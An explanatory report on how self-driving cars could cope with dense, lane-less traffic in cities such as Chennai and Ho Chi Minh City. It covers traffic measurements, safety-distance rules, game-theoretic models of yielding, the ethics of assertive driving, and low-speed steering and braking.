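# Self-driving cars in dense and informal traffic: low-speed control, negotiation and market entry

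## Dense traffic, informal traffic and the limits set for self-driving cars

A self-driving car is a car that software can steer, brake and accelerate with little or no human help. In 2020 the American company Waymo became the first to offer taxi rides to the public with nobody at the wheel. Several companies now run robotaxis, which are self-driving cars that offer paid rides, in parts of certain cities, some of them with a safety driver on board. In many other cities traffic is dense, drivers ignore lane markings, and motorbikes, carts and pedestrians settle who goes first by edging forward. A self-driving car there would have to steer and brake to within centimetres at little more than walking pace, among people who may expect it to give way.

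Traffic in Ho Chi Minh City keeps to the right, so a driver turning left at a jammed junction must cross the oncoming stream. Many riders cannot see the signal from where they stand, so when the light changes, one or two at the back of the queue honk to tell those at the front, a habit that a columnist for the Vietnamese outlet Tuoi Tre News finds "supportive and welcoming". The car driver rolls forward with the rest. Local drivers cut diagonally across the junction and keep moving, according to a visiting academic's account published by Texas State University. A driving instructor elsewhere would teach them to stop in the middle and wait for a break in the oncoming traffic. Within three or four seconds, motorbikes making the same turn have moved up on the sheltered side of the car and are using it as a shield. Oncoming riders pass behind it, through space that the next turning car has left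 for them. When a rider cuts across the bonnet, the driver eases off, lets the rider through and rolls on. After ten seconds the car has covered perhaps 15 m and is entering the side street, though its driver has never had a clear gap.

### Three kinds of heavy traffic

Traffic in a motorway jam is slow and dense but orderly. Each driver has one vehicle ahead, one behind and a painted line on either side, and mostly has to keep a distance and stay alert.

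Dense city traffic that keeps to the rules is harder because streams cross and the driver has to watch many more road users, including people walking and cycling among the cars. But when two road users' paths conflict, right-of-way rules usually give one of them priority. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes long-used models of junctions without lights, in which a driver on the side road waits for a gap of about 6 seconds to cross or about 4 seconds to merge, while a driver with priority only has to react to the car ahead. Motorcycles make traffic less orderly, but some order remains. In drone footage of central Athens, *A Hybrid Microscopic Model for Multimodal Traffic with Empirical Observations* (2022) found that cars kept to the marked lanes while motorcycles formed lanes of their own.

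In informal traffic, road users settle right of way largely by movement, horn and gesture, whatever the written rules are. Informal traffic is often also lane-less, meaning that vehicles of different widths fill the road without keeping to lanes, but people can negotiate priority on streets where drivers do keep to lanes. The written law may be the same as elsewhere. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models reason about driving in different countries, gives pedestrians priority at an unsignalled crossing in both Britain and India, but its expected behaviour is an early stop for a British driver and "Yield by law; in practice slow and assert with mixed traffic" for an Indian one. This is the benchmark's description of a norm, not a measurement, though field studies suggest the same.

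*An analysis of the interactions between vehicle groups at intersections* (Tuan and Shimizu, 2010) found that vehicles at junctions in Hanoi contest the crossing in groups. In its model of left-turning groups, a "total gap" that combined the distance ahead with the distance to the side strongly influenced whether a group's leader went. More motorcycles in a group could make the riders at its head more aggressive. Expected waiting time influenced car drivers leading a group, but not motorcyclists. A driver who watches for a 6-second gap would overlook most of these factors.

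When a signal in Delhi turns red, two-wheelers creep forward between the stopped cars until they reach the front, which traffic engineers call seepage. A car that was first at the line may have a dozen riders ahead of it when the light turns green. Singh and Rao (2018), in *Modelling of Seepage Behaviour Using Available Gaps at Signalized Intersection*, built a simulation that reproduced seepage and compared it with VISSIM, a widely used commercial traffic simulator. VISSIM did not reproduce seepage, even after they calibrated it with values from an earlier Indian study. Developers who test a self-driving car in standard simulation software therefore need to check that the simulated riders behave like real ones.

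Informal traffic has rules, but they can differ between cities that share a national traffic code, as they do in Vietnam. A second Tuoi Tre News columnist, who lived in Ho Chi Minh City for a decade, sums up giving way there as "whoever dares, wins". The same writer reports, with some disbelief, that car drivers in Da Nang have started stopping five metres back at red lights to leave the front for motorbikes.

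### How the car drives, and where it may

The software in a self-driving car does four jobs many times a second. Sensing uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to work out what is around the ego vehicle, the engineers' name for the self-driving car whose decisions are being discussed. Prediction estimates where each of those people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a path and speed for the same few seconds, trading progress against comfort and clearance, which is the distance between the outer edges of the ego vehicle and the nearest object. Finally, control turns the plan into steering, braking and power, and corrects the car when it drifts from the plan. Some recent systems train a single neural network to do several of these jobs at once. *Towards Autonomous Driving in Dense, Heterogeneous, and Unstructured Traffic*,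 a University of Maryland dissertation, gives three reasons the work is harder in places like Delhi: there are more road users to track, they differ more in size and in how they can move, and many of them break the rules that prediction would otherwise rely on.

Engineers and regulators grade automation on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the standards body SAE International, and Levels 2 to 4 are the relevant ones here. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, under set conditions, the system also watches the road, and the human may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the system needs no human fallback within its set conditions. If it cannot continue, it must bring the car to a stable stop by itself, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. The levels describe who is responsible for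 what and are a poor guide to driving skill. A Level 2 car can cross a chaotic junction because its driver takes over whenever it needs to negotiate with other road users, whereas a Level 4 car has to negotiate by itself. Ho Chi Minh City announced a three-month pilot of Level 4 vehicles in its own traffic in July 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Ho Chi Minh City to pilot level-4 self-driving vehicles* (2026).

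The "set conditions" for an automated driving system are called its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the stated places, roads, speeds, hours, weather and traffic for which its makers designed it. Mercedes-Benz, for example, sold a Level 3 system that worked in highway traffic jams at up to 64 km/h, until the company dropped it in January 2026 in favour of a Level 2 product. The system required heavy traffic, but the left turn in Ho Chi Minh City was far outside its ODD. Readers therefore learn little from the word "congestion" in a description of an ODD unless they know which kind of heavy traffic the makers meant. Standards and permits vary a good deal in how they word such limits.

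### Slow, close and crowded

Low speed should make driving easier because the car can stop in a shorter distance. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², a firm stop on dry road. The car needs about 33 m to stop from 50 km/h, but only 2.4 m from 2 m/s (7 km/h). Software that reacted in 0.3 seconds would cut the 2.4 m to 1 m. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so the faster car also carries nearly fifty times as much energy into a collision. Low speed protects people inside vehicles better than it protects vulnerable road users, the pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists who have no vehicle body around them. A car at walking pace can still knock over a rider and roll onto their leg.

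The same streets that keep speeds low also leave vehicles little space. In *Beyond Lanes*, Agrawal, Asaithambi and colleagues (2026) used a swarm of drones to record about 550 m of a nominally six-lane main road in Chennai at peak hours. They tracked every vehicle 25 times a second and measured the gaps between vehicles and the ones they were following, at a standstill and at steady speed.

| Chennai, congested traffic (Agrawal and colleagues) | Two-wheelers | Auto-rickshaws | Cars |
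|---|---|---|---|
| Median length × width | 2.01 × 0.73 m | 2.92 × 1.35 m | 4.42 × 1.85 m |
| Median gap ahead at a standstill | 0.55 m | 0.83 m | 1.32 m |
| Median time gap when following | 0.49 s | 0.81 s | 1.21 s |
| Mean forward speed | 2.5 m/s | 2.1 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| Spread of sideways speed (standard deviation) | 0.25 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.09 m/s |

The typical Chennai driver keeps a safer distance than the pictures suggest. The time gap of 1.21 seconds in the car column is about 2.5 m at 2 m/s, roughly what the driver in the calculation above would need if the vehicle in front stopped dead. Riders keep only about 1.2 m at their mean speed but would need over 3 m with a one-second reaction time, so they must be counting on the vehicle ahead to keep moving or on their own ability to swerve.

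In dense traffic, motorbikes can move into the gap ahead of a self-driving car from the side. A gap of 2.5 m is longer than a motorbike, and a rider who enters it leaves the car less than half a metre. If the car brakes to restore its distance, it makes room for the next rider. There can be many such riders nearby. In one of the densest patches that Agrawal and colleagues describe, there was one vehicle for every 3 m² of road, and 83% of the vehicles were two-wheelers. A single car, by comparison, covers about 8 m². The speed of such traffic does not depend on density alone. One patch with 0.085 vehicles per square metre, mostly two-wheelers, flowed at 8.6 m/s, while another that was only slightly denser but full of larger vehicles hardly moved.

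The Chennai jam as a whole resembled traffic in lanes, with stop-and-go waves that travelled backwards at 3.7 to 4.6 m/s, within the range earlier studies report for such traffic. The differences were in the metre or two around each vehicle. The recordings cover one stretch of road between junctions, so they leave out the places where most of the negotiation happens, and the standstill gaps at a crossing may well be smaller.

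Slow traffic can thus be easy or hard for a self-driving car, depending on which part of driving limits it. A speed of 7 km/h greatly reduces the danger of a hard collision. But the car must also hold its place in the stream without touching anyone or giving way indefinitely, a skill it may rarely need even in years of driving in lanes. These numbers don't show how far experience from orderly cities carries over.

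### What people predicted in 2016 and 2017

Travis Kalanick, then chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, visited Delhi in December 2016. He said India would be "one of the last places to get autonomous vehicles" and countries with a more structured way of driving would get them first, according to domain-b's *Uber to see profits in India ‘soon’, not looking at mergers* (2016). Firstpost's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick says India will be the last place* (2016) reports that he made a similar remark on television "in a lighter mood". Few people repeated his caveat, quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Uber’s Engineers In India Are Working On Mapping For Self-Driving Cars*, that "major unexpected advances in artificial intelligence" would bring the cars to India sooner. Such advances have since happened, so his forecast is a weak guide to the present.

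A Bloomberg reporter saw the difficulty first-hand in 2017. Since 2013, Roshy John, who ran the robotics business at Tata Consultancy Services, had been fitting a Tata Nano, a very small and cheap hatchback, with sensors and a robotic system for the steering and pedals. *Chaotic Indian roads challenge designers of driverless cars*, as the story was titled on BusinessLIVE, describes a run through Bangalore at 40 km/h with frequent, jerky stops. The car stopped for a cow and for a banana stem that a shopkeeper threw into the road. When it stopped "the required 4m short" of the vehicle in front, other drivers honked and shouted.

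Four metres is three times the median standstill gap for cars in the later Chennai data, where nine in ten cars kept gaps of 2.6 m or less. An auto-rickshaw would fit in it with a metre to spare. Traffic was thin that Sunday morning, so crowding cannot explain the honking. The car was breaking a local expectation about spacing, a problem of informality that would have remained on an emptier road. One ride in a small team's prototype is weak evidence of what better-funded systems could do, then or now. Sensing was a clearer weakness at the time. Nitin Pai of the sister company Tata Elxsi told the reporter that its system could not identify 15% of the vehicles on Indian roads, even after training on hundreds of photographs.

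Other informed people were hardly more hopeful than Kalanick. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, agreed with the forecast on a visit soon afterwards. John said driverless cars for public use were at least ten years off, which meant mid-2027 at the earliest. *Technology Interventions for Road Safety and Beyond* (Jawahar and Padmanabhan, 2019) called autonomous driving in India "likely far off" because of road conditions, and cited an estimate that 59% of the country's driving licences had gone to people who took no test. In February 2026, Pichai told an audience in New Delhi about taking his 83-year-old father for a Waymo ride in San Francisco (*No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, Pichai, 2026). His father said that handling India's crowded streets would be a greater feat, and Pichai replied that they were "still working on that one".

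All these forecasts are based on traffic, but India's rules would have delayed robotaxis even if every driver had kept to a lane. In 2017 the rules forbade autonomous cars on public streets, so John's Nano kept its ordinary controls and an alert driver. Tata Elxsi had asked for permission to run road tests and was waiting for the government to amend the law. Autocar India's *India clears path for self-driving and vehicle safety technology* reports that car radar also needed a radio spectrum licence until the government lifted that requirement in 2026.

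## Theory: why a car that waits for a safe gap can stop moving

Kalanick and others expected self-driving cars to reach India last, but they did not explain how disorderly traffic would stop a cautious car. Theorists have tried to explain it, some starting from how the software predicts people's behavior, some from the distance a provably safe car must keep, and some from what other road users do once they know the car will give way.

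### Predicting people one at a time

Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem in 2010. In a dense enough crowd, a planner classifies every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops, though a person in the same place would get through. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the full argument, which concerns small robots among pedestrians but applies equally to a car among motorbikes.

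The planner first predicts where each person will be, often by assuming that people keep their present speed and direction, with some random variation. The uncertainty grows the further ahead it predicts. If its estimate of a pedestrian's velocity is accurate to within 0.3 m/s, the predicted position is uncertain by 0.3 m after one second and 0.9 m after three. To be fairly sure of missing the pedestrian at three seconds, the planner keeps the car out of a circle with twice that radius, 1.8 m, which covers about 10 m². In a thin crowd of one person per 10 m², the circles' combined area is about equal to that of the floor. At one person per square metre, a typical spot lies inside about ten circles.

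The planner then scores possible paths by length and risk of collision, and picks the one with the best score. It repeats the calculation whenever new observations arrive, but each time the circles a few seconds ahead are as large as before. When every path crosses several circles, standing still or making a wide detour may score best.

Several research groups worked on better prediction, but Trautman showed that even perfect prediction cannot be enough. If a planner has the exact future path of everyone in the area, it rates each possible path for the robot only by its length and by which of those fixed paths it hits. As more people enter the same area, they use up the free space, so the best remaining path gets worse, and eventually no free path is left. Uncertain predictions add to the problem, because each person might then be in more places. A planner that treats other people's movements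 as fixed will therefore fail at some density, however good its predictions. A row of friends walking shoulder to shoulder can be enough to send it on a detour, even if they would happily part to let someone through.

People get through crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman's remedy treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. The software considers whole sets of paths, one for the robot and one for each person. It multiplies the likelihood of each set by a factor for every pair at every moment:

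1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room people keep, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 where two paths meet, 0.4 at a distance of h and almost 1 at 3h. A set of paths in which the robot goes straight and two people each shift half a step aside can then be more likely than one in which the robot stops. The robot follows its own path from the most likely set.

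Trautman rejected a simpler remedy, in which the software assumes that everyone will give way to whatever path the robot picks. Such a robot would be dangerous to anyone who didn't. The joint model predicts cooperation too, but if a person keeps coming, it lowers the predicted chance that they will give way, and the robot goes around them.

The proof holds only for the planner it describes. It covers a fixed area and a fixed period, so a robot that can wait for the crowd to thin may get through later, though waiting is little help at a junction where the stream lasts for hours. Researchers have also moved on from that design. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) reports that models of joint avoidance were commonplace in crowd navigation by 2017. The freezing argument is a good reason to avoid one design, but it is little help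 in predicting whether a present-day car will freeze.

Joint planning is hard to compute because there are so many possible combinations of paths. If each of five people can step in any of eight directions at each of five moments, there are 8²⁵ combinations, or about 4 × 10²². Trautman and Patel cut the planning time to about 0.2 seconds on a laptop by starting from a few likely sets of paths and improving those, but this method can miss the best answer.

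It is also hard to know how much cooperation to expect. Trautman (2017) points out in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* that a planner moves too cautiously if it underestimates cooperation and too aggressively if it overestimates it. Trautman and Patel warn that a model tuned to one set of recordings may do badly elsewhere. Values of h and α that suit a campus cafeteria could easily be wrong for Chennai, where riders stop half a metre from the vehicle in front.

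### A distance that is always safe

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper by engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of safety rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car that obeys them should never cause a crash, provided that other road users stay within assumed limits on how sharply they brake, accelerate and swerve. The car's planner chooses its path, while RSS determines which moves are allowed and when the car must brake.

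The rule for following imagines a bad moment. The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind speeds up until it responds and then brakes only gently. To avoid contact, the car behind needs at least this distance:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe distance, bumper to bumper (zero if the formula gives a negative number) | to be found |
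| v₁ | Speed of the car behind | 3 m/s |
| v₂ | Speed of the vehicle ahead | 3 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the car behind | 0.5 s |
| a | Its greatest acceleration before it responds | 2 m/s² |
| b | The least braking it applies afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | The hardest braking by the vehicle ahead | 8 m/s² |

In the example, the car covers 1.5 m at its original speed before it responds, and another 0.25 m because it may be accelerating. It is then travelling at 4 m/s and needs 2 m to stop. Subtracting the 0.56 m that the vehicle ahead covers while stopping gives a safe distance of about 3.2 m.

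A typical Chennai motorbike fits into that gap with 0.6 m to spare at each end. Under RSS, a rider who moves in from the side is to blame, and at first the car must only avoid steering closer. But if the rider stays, the car must restore a safe distance when it can do so without causing another crash. It has to drop back 2.6 m, which delays it by almost 0.9 seconds relative to the surrounding traffic. If a new rider arrived every 0.9 seconds and none left, a car that restored the full distance each time would make no progress.

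The formula requires less distance at low speed, however. At 2 m/s, the mean speed of cars in the Chennai jam, the safe distance is 2.1 m, barely longer than a motorbike. At 0.5 m/s it is under 0.8 m, and a rider can fit no more than a front wheel into the gap. Riders cutting in are therefore most disruptive when traffic is dense but still moving at jogging pace, and less so when it slows to a crawl. A different rule matters at a standstill, where a car may not set off while its distance is unsafe. With the example's values, it needs about 0.4 m behind a stationary vehicle, so a rider who stops 30 cm from the bumper holds the car in place until one of them moves away.

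Such a car differs from local drivers in how it responds when a rider cuts in, not in the length of the gap it keeps. At 3 m/s, the median time gap that car drivers keep in Chennai equals 3.6 m, which is more than RSS requires, and riders presumably cut in on those drivers too. A human driver can tolerate a short gap for a few seconds and trust the rider to keep moving, whereas RSS requires the car to restore the distance.

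The sideways rule is similar. Two vehicles side by side must have enough room for each to swerve towards the other during the response time, straighten up, and still be a small distance μ apart. The rule includes μ because no vehicle runs perfectly straight. If each vehicle accelerates sideways at 1 m/s² for half a second and then brakes sideways at the same rate, it drifts 25 cm, so the pair need 50 cm plus μ.

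Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when both the distance along the road and the distance to the side are too short. When a rider alongside comes too close, the car must first stop moving sideways, but it can keep rolling forward. With riders close on both sides, it can't steer towards either, so it has to go straight or brake.

For a pedestrian standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues arrive at a margin of 50 cm. This is how far the pedestrian could get by accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second and then stopping at the same rate. The car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius, so its own stopping distance comes on top. With the example's values, a car heading for the pedestrian at 3 m/s has to start braking 4.25 m away, and a stopped car may not set off towards anyone within about 0.9 m. In a crowd of one person per square metre, a car 1.85 m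 wide would have someone in its path every 54 cm on average. It would stay where it was until people moved. (The paper also gives a distance of roughly 15 m for a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, but its own parameters yield about 5 m.)

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the criticism that RSS would make cars too timid. They reject the idea that a careful car must never make anyone else adjust, because such a car would block traffic. Under RSS, a car on a side road may pull out as long as drivers on the main road can still stop, a provision they call "crucial in dense traffic". With the other values unchanged, a rider who approaches at 3 m/s and needs one second to respond can stop in 7.1 m, so the car may enter if the rider is farther away than that. At the same speed, the traditional 6-second gap would be 18 m.

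Another of their principles is that right of way is "given, not taken". A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to do so. This protects the ego vehicle once it has edged in at a safe distance, because other drivers must then let it finish its manoeuvre. It also stops the ego vehicle from insisting on right of way when a rider has failed to yield.

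The reply shows that the car need not wait for an empty road. But dense traffic seldom has a 7 m gap. The required distance falls to 3.1 m if the rider slows to 1 m/s, but RSS offers no method for getting riders to slow down. Traffic without lanes adds another problem. When another vehicle's route is unknown, the car must satisfy the rules for every route that vehicle might take, and a motorbike in a swarm has many. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the rules to the unmarked roundabout at the Arc de Triomphe because its routes are still clear. Their stated aim was cars that could drive "anywhere in the developed countries", so they may not have considered traffic like Chennai's.

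Developers can also shorten the distance by changing the parameters, and each change has a price.

| Change to the example | Safe distance at 3 m/s | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 m | A motorbike fits |
| Assume the vehicle ahead could stop instantly | 3.8 m | More room for riders to cut in |
| Assume the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 4 m/s² | 2.6 m | No guarantee if it does |
| Respond in 0.3 s | 2.0 m | Sensing must be faster and just as reliable |
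| Brake at 8 m/s² | 2.2 m | Violent stops, which a wet road may not allow |
| Respond in 0.3 s and brake at 8 m/s² | 1.2 m | Both of the last two |

The last row would keep motorbikes out, but it would shift some of the danger to riders behind the car. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 3 m/s stops in 0.56 m. A typical Chennai rider, who follows too closely to stop in time, would have to swerve or hit the car. Under RSS, the rider would be responsible for the collision, but that would not protect them from injury. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, since doing so amounts to a public decision about what road users may assume of each other.

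### The game of Chicken

People also learn what a car will do. Game theorists study this with Chicken, a game in which two road users head for the same spot and each chooses whether to go or yield without knowing the other's choice. Let T be the delay from yielding, in seconds, and let C be the number of seconds a person would give up to avoid a crash.

| Your cost | The other goes | The other yields |
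|---|---|---|
| You go | C | 0 |
| You yield | T | T |

If the other side goes with probability p, your expected loss is pC if you go and T if you yield. Going is better when p is below T/C, yielding is better when p is above it, and the two are equal at T/C. So if both sides go with probability T/C, neither can gain by changing, and this is the game's mixed equilibrium. If yielding means a 2-second delay and a crash is as bad as a million-second delay, each side goes in two encounters per million, and they crash in four per trillion.

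Now suppose that everyone knows the car always yields. Its p is zero, so the other side loses nothing by going and loses T by yielding. The other side therefore always goes, and the car loses T at every meeting. If people arrive more often than once every T seconds, the car never moves. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* adds the condition that the car must have enough distance to brake. At walking pace it nearly always does, so low speed makes the car safer to push in front of.

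This game explains the exploitation better than the remedy. In the mixed equilibrium, each side still expects to lose T, the same as if it always yielded, so a car gains nothing just by being unpredictable. It gains if the other side believes that p is above T/C and stops, and the car then sees this and goes, but the game can't include that sequence because both sides move only once, at the same time.

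*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara, Markkula and colleagues, 2018) therefore spreads the game over a series of turns, in a model called Sequential Chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point along two rows of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). If only one slows, that one has yielded and the other passes first. If they make the same choice, they stay level and get closer together. If they are still level when they reach the last squares, they crash.

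The model works backwards, starting with the values of crashing and of getting through. It treats each earlier position as a small game of Chicken whose payoffs are the values of the four positions that could follow. As the two players get closer, the best strategy for each is to slow with a probability that rises towards one half. Soni and Fox (2026) explain in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* that the chance that a player has yielded keeps growing as they approach but never quite reaches 1.

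Some risk always remains. If each side independently slows with probability s on each turn, they stay level when both slow or neither does, which has probability s² + (1 − s)². This is never less than one half, so the chance that they are still level after ten turns is at least 1 in 1,024, however severe the crash would be. More turns would lower this minimum, but never to zero.

No regulator would accept such odds, but they depend heavily on what the model leaves out. Its players cannot steer, wave or sound a horn, and they cannot stop, because the game might then never end. At 2 m/s a real car with quick software can stop in about a metre, so if neither player yielded, a standoff would be more likely than a crash. Fox and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases in which position is the only signal of intent, and suggest adding other signals to reduce the risk. Two road users are also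 rarely level. Soni and Fox note that if both knew their positions exactly, the nearer one would go first, so the game arises only when they are unsure who is ahead.

The one-move game also gives an implausible result when the stakes are unequal. Each side's chance of going has to leave the other side indifferent between going and yielding, so it depends on the other side's potential losses rather than its own. A pedestrian who could die would then go more often than a car that risks a dent. In North America the pedestrian usually concedes, according to *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's. Sequential Chicken gives a more plausible result, in which the car wins more encounters, though accounts differ on how the two sides' behaviour changes. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) have the weaker side yielding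 more often. Soni and Fox have the stronger side yielding less often while the pedestrian's behaviour stays the same.

People may also feel less safe in front of a machine than the argument implies. With the values used above, a pedestrian should yield if they believe the car fails to stop more than twice in a million meetings. Few people can be that sure of any car, so this doubt exists even if the developer has not programmed a threat. It deters people less at low speed, where the likely injury is a bruise. If a pedestrian considers a knock only as bad as losing 10,000 seconds, they would give up 2 seconds to yield only if they believed the car failed more than once in 5,000 meetings. A good safety record would weaken the deterrent further.

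### Threats that stop short of a collision

The same arithmetic applies to milder penalties. Suppose pushing in front of the self-driving car brings a penalty worth S seconds, with probability q. Someone who would lose T seconds by waiting should wait only if qS is greater than T. A mild penalty therefore has to be frequent, and it cannot work at all if S is smaller than T. If a car driver would lose 2 seconds by waiting and 5 seconds when the self-driving car blocks the way, the driver should yield if it blocks more than 40% of the time. A motorcyclist facing the same wait, who can slip round the bonnet in 1 second, has no reason to yield even if the car blocks every time.

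Camara and Fox list several possible penalties, including horns and jets of water, but favour invading personal space. The anthropologist Edward Hall defined an intimate zone within 0.45 m of a person and a personal zone from 0.45 m to 1.2 m. A car that comes inside 1.2 m makes most people uncomfortable without touching them. In Soni and Fox's trial with a very slow vehicle, pedestrians behaved as if a "crash" were only as bad as losing 3 seconds, which could mean they were avoiding discomfort more than injury.

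RSS leaves a little room for this. With the example's values, a creeping car can get to about 0.9 m from a standing pedestrian, inside the personal zone, before it has to stop. But discomfort depends on custom, and a bumper 0.9 m away is unlikely to make a Chennai rider who queues at 0.55 m uncomfortable.

A car moving at a crawl also does little to deter pedestrians from crossing in front of it. Camara and Fox define a zone in which the pedestrian depends on the driver, because the car can still stop but the pedestrian can no longer get across in time. For a car 1.85 m wide moving at 2 m/s, and a pedestrian crossing at 1.4 m/s, the zone runs from about 1 m to 2.6 m ahead of the bumper. If the car slows to 0.5 m/s, the zone shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.7 m.

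Creeping works mainly by taking up space, so it doesn't need riders to believe that the car might hit them. A car that moves forward at 0.5 m/s leaves no gap long enough for a motorbike, and once its nose is in the junction, riders have to go round it or stop. The Ho Chi Minh City driver who turned left without a clear gap relied on this and threatened nobody. RSS permits creeping if each advance leaves other road users room to brake. Creeping still can't guarantee progress, because riders who can pass in front will keep doing so.

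### Whether a company may programme a threat

Camara and Fox call it "undesirable and unethical" to provoke an occasional crash on purpose. They add that a court might treat a death from such a crash as premeditated, and so as murder rather than manslaughter. A company that programmes its cars to hit people now and then has made that decision in advance for a whole fleet, unlike a human driver who bluffs and misjudges in the moment.

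The policy is dangerous even if cars very rarely refuse to yield, because the theory assumes that everybody understands the threat, and some people won't. Under the mixed equilibrium, a fleet that has a million such meetings a day would refuse to yield in two of them. If one person in a hundred doesn't respond, because they are a child, are blind or are looking at a phone, the fleet would hit about seven people a year.

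Always yielding may also carry risks. People who get used to stepping in front of self-driving cars may do the same to a human driver who isn't ready. An article in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes simulations in which the differences between automated and human driving could lead to more crashes while both share the road. These risks are a reason to make self-driving cars predictable and to let them hold their place when others can easily stop, provided they still avoid hitting anyone.

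In 2018, Britain's law reform bodies, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, asked the public when it might be appropriate for a self-driving car to edge through pedestrians. The consultation as a whole drew 178 responses, by the Law Commission's count. About 30 respondents argued for edging through, most only in particular circumstances or with safeguards, according to Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate*. Many thought the car should hand control back to a human first, which is impossible in a robotaxi without a driver. Some called edging through "crazy". Charles Fox, who helped develop Sequential Chicken, replied that a vehicle must be able to make a credible threat of hitting people, or of imposing some other penalty on them, "in order to make any progress at all". The arithmetic above supports only his weaker claim, about other penalties, and only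 where those penalties outweigh the wait.

Respondents also disagreed about who should decide how assertive a car may be. Fox reported informal talks with a car maker known for "assertiveness and masculinity" that had shown interest in making its cars' behaviour in such encounters match the brand. According to the analysis published by the Scottish Law Commission, Transport Systems Catapult feared that manufacturers would compete by making cars that cut in more aggressively. The British developer Wayve expected national law to settle whether a car may nudge through pedestrians. FiveAI, another developer, wanted the government to set common principles for choices that favour one group's safety over another's. There is a good case for common rules on assertiveness too, because an aggressive car saves time for the company's customers by putting other people at risk.

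In January 2022 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2022) issued final recommendations that would make the company behind a fully self-driving system liable in place of the human driver, as reported in TransportXtra's *Law Commission recommends Automated Vehicles Act with new regulatory powers*. This rule would discourage programmed threats, but it would also give the company a reason to make its cars yield too readily, because the company would answer for every crash while its passengers and the drivers behind them put up with most of the delay.

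## Control analysis: steering and braking within centimetres at walking pace

A self-driving car that creeps into a junction at 0.5 m/s has to stop almost at once when a rider cuts in. If its software reacts in 0.3 seconds and the car then brakes at 3 m/s², it travels 19 cm before stopping, including 15 cm before the brakes act. Human drivers do this without much thought. For a computer, controlling speed is harder than steering.

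### Steering

Engineers usually plan low-speed driving with the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. Four equations then describe the car's motion, with a dash for the rate at which a quantity changes:

x′ = v cos φ,  y′ = v sin φ,  φ′ = (v / L) tan δ,  v′ = a

Here x and y are the position of the middle of the rear axle, φ is the direction the car faces, v is its speed and L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. The software controls only the angle of the front wheels, δ, and the acceleration, a.

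The model works as long as the tyres hardly slip sideways. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that sideways acceleration should stay below half of what tyre friction allows, a limit of about 4.9 m/s² on a dry road. Cars in a jam stay far below that limit. Pan, Tian and Song (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural State-Space Modeling of Battery-Electric Vehicle Dynamics*, recorded 16 parking manoeuvres by a Chinese electric saloon. Its front wheels turn by up to 33° and its wheelbase is 3.0 m, so the tightest circle its rear axle can follow has a radius of 4.6 m. At 2 m/s on that circle, the sideways acceleration is only 0.9 m/s². In the recordings, which reached about 3 km/h, the third equation accounted for 99.7% of the variation in how fast the car turned.

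Models that include tyre forces are more accurate at higher speeds, but they calculate slip by dividing by the car's speed, so they become numerically unstable as that speed nears zero. *Numerically Stable Dynamic Bicycle Model for Discrete-time Control* (2020) presents a version that avoids this problem. Parking software still generally plans with simpler models that leave out tyre forces.

In the equations, steering doesn't move the car when v is zero, so any controller can shift it sideways only by rolling it forward. On full lock, the saloon needs about 3 m of road to move half a metre to one side and straighten up again. If it has only 1.3 m, the median gap in front of a stationary car in the Chennai recordings, it can shift by about 9 cm. A car boxed in by riders therefore can't steer its way out, so its planner has to choose a side several metres earlier.

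In a steady turn on full lock, the saloon's rear axle follows a path almost 0.9 m inside that of the front axle. A car turning past a stationary motorbike can therefore clear it with the front corner and still scrape it with the rear door.

### Moving off, creeping and stopping

Engineers at Fiat's research centre tested a Jeep Renegade that drove itself at 5 and 10 km/h. In *Trajectory Planning and Vehicle Control at low speed for home zone manoeuvres*, Borrello, Raffone and colleagues report that it steered almost the same path on the road as in simulation, but its speed matched less well. They attribute the speed difference to engine and gearbox effects that their simulation left out.

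One of these complications is creep, the tendency of many cars to roll forward when the driver lifts off the brake. Dominguez, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Dynamics Model Identification of an Electric Car*, measured it on a Renault Zoe they had converted to computer control. With no throttle, the car accelerated to about 8 km/h on level ground. This is slightly above the average speed of cars in the Chennai jam, so a Zoe there would spend most of its time braking against its own motor. Regenerative braking, in which the motor slows the car by charging the battery, worked only above about 8 km/h, so the friction brakes did all the slowing below that speed. Makers can programme creep differently, so the exact figure applies only to this model.

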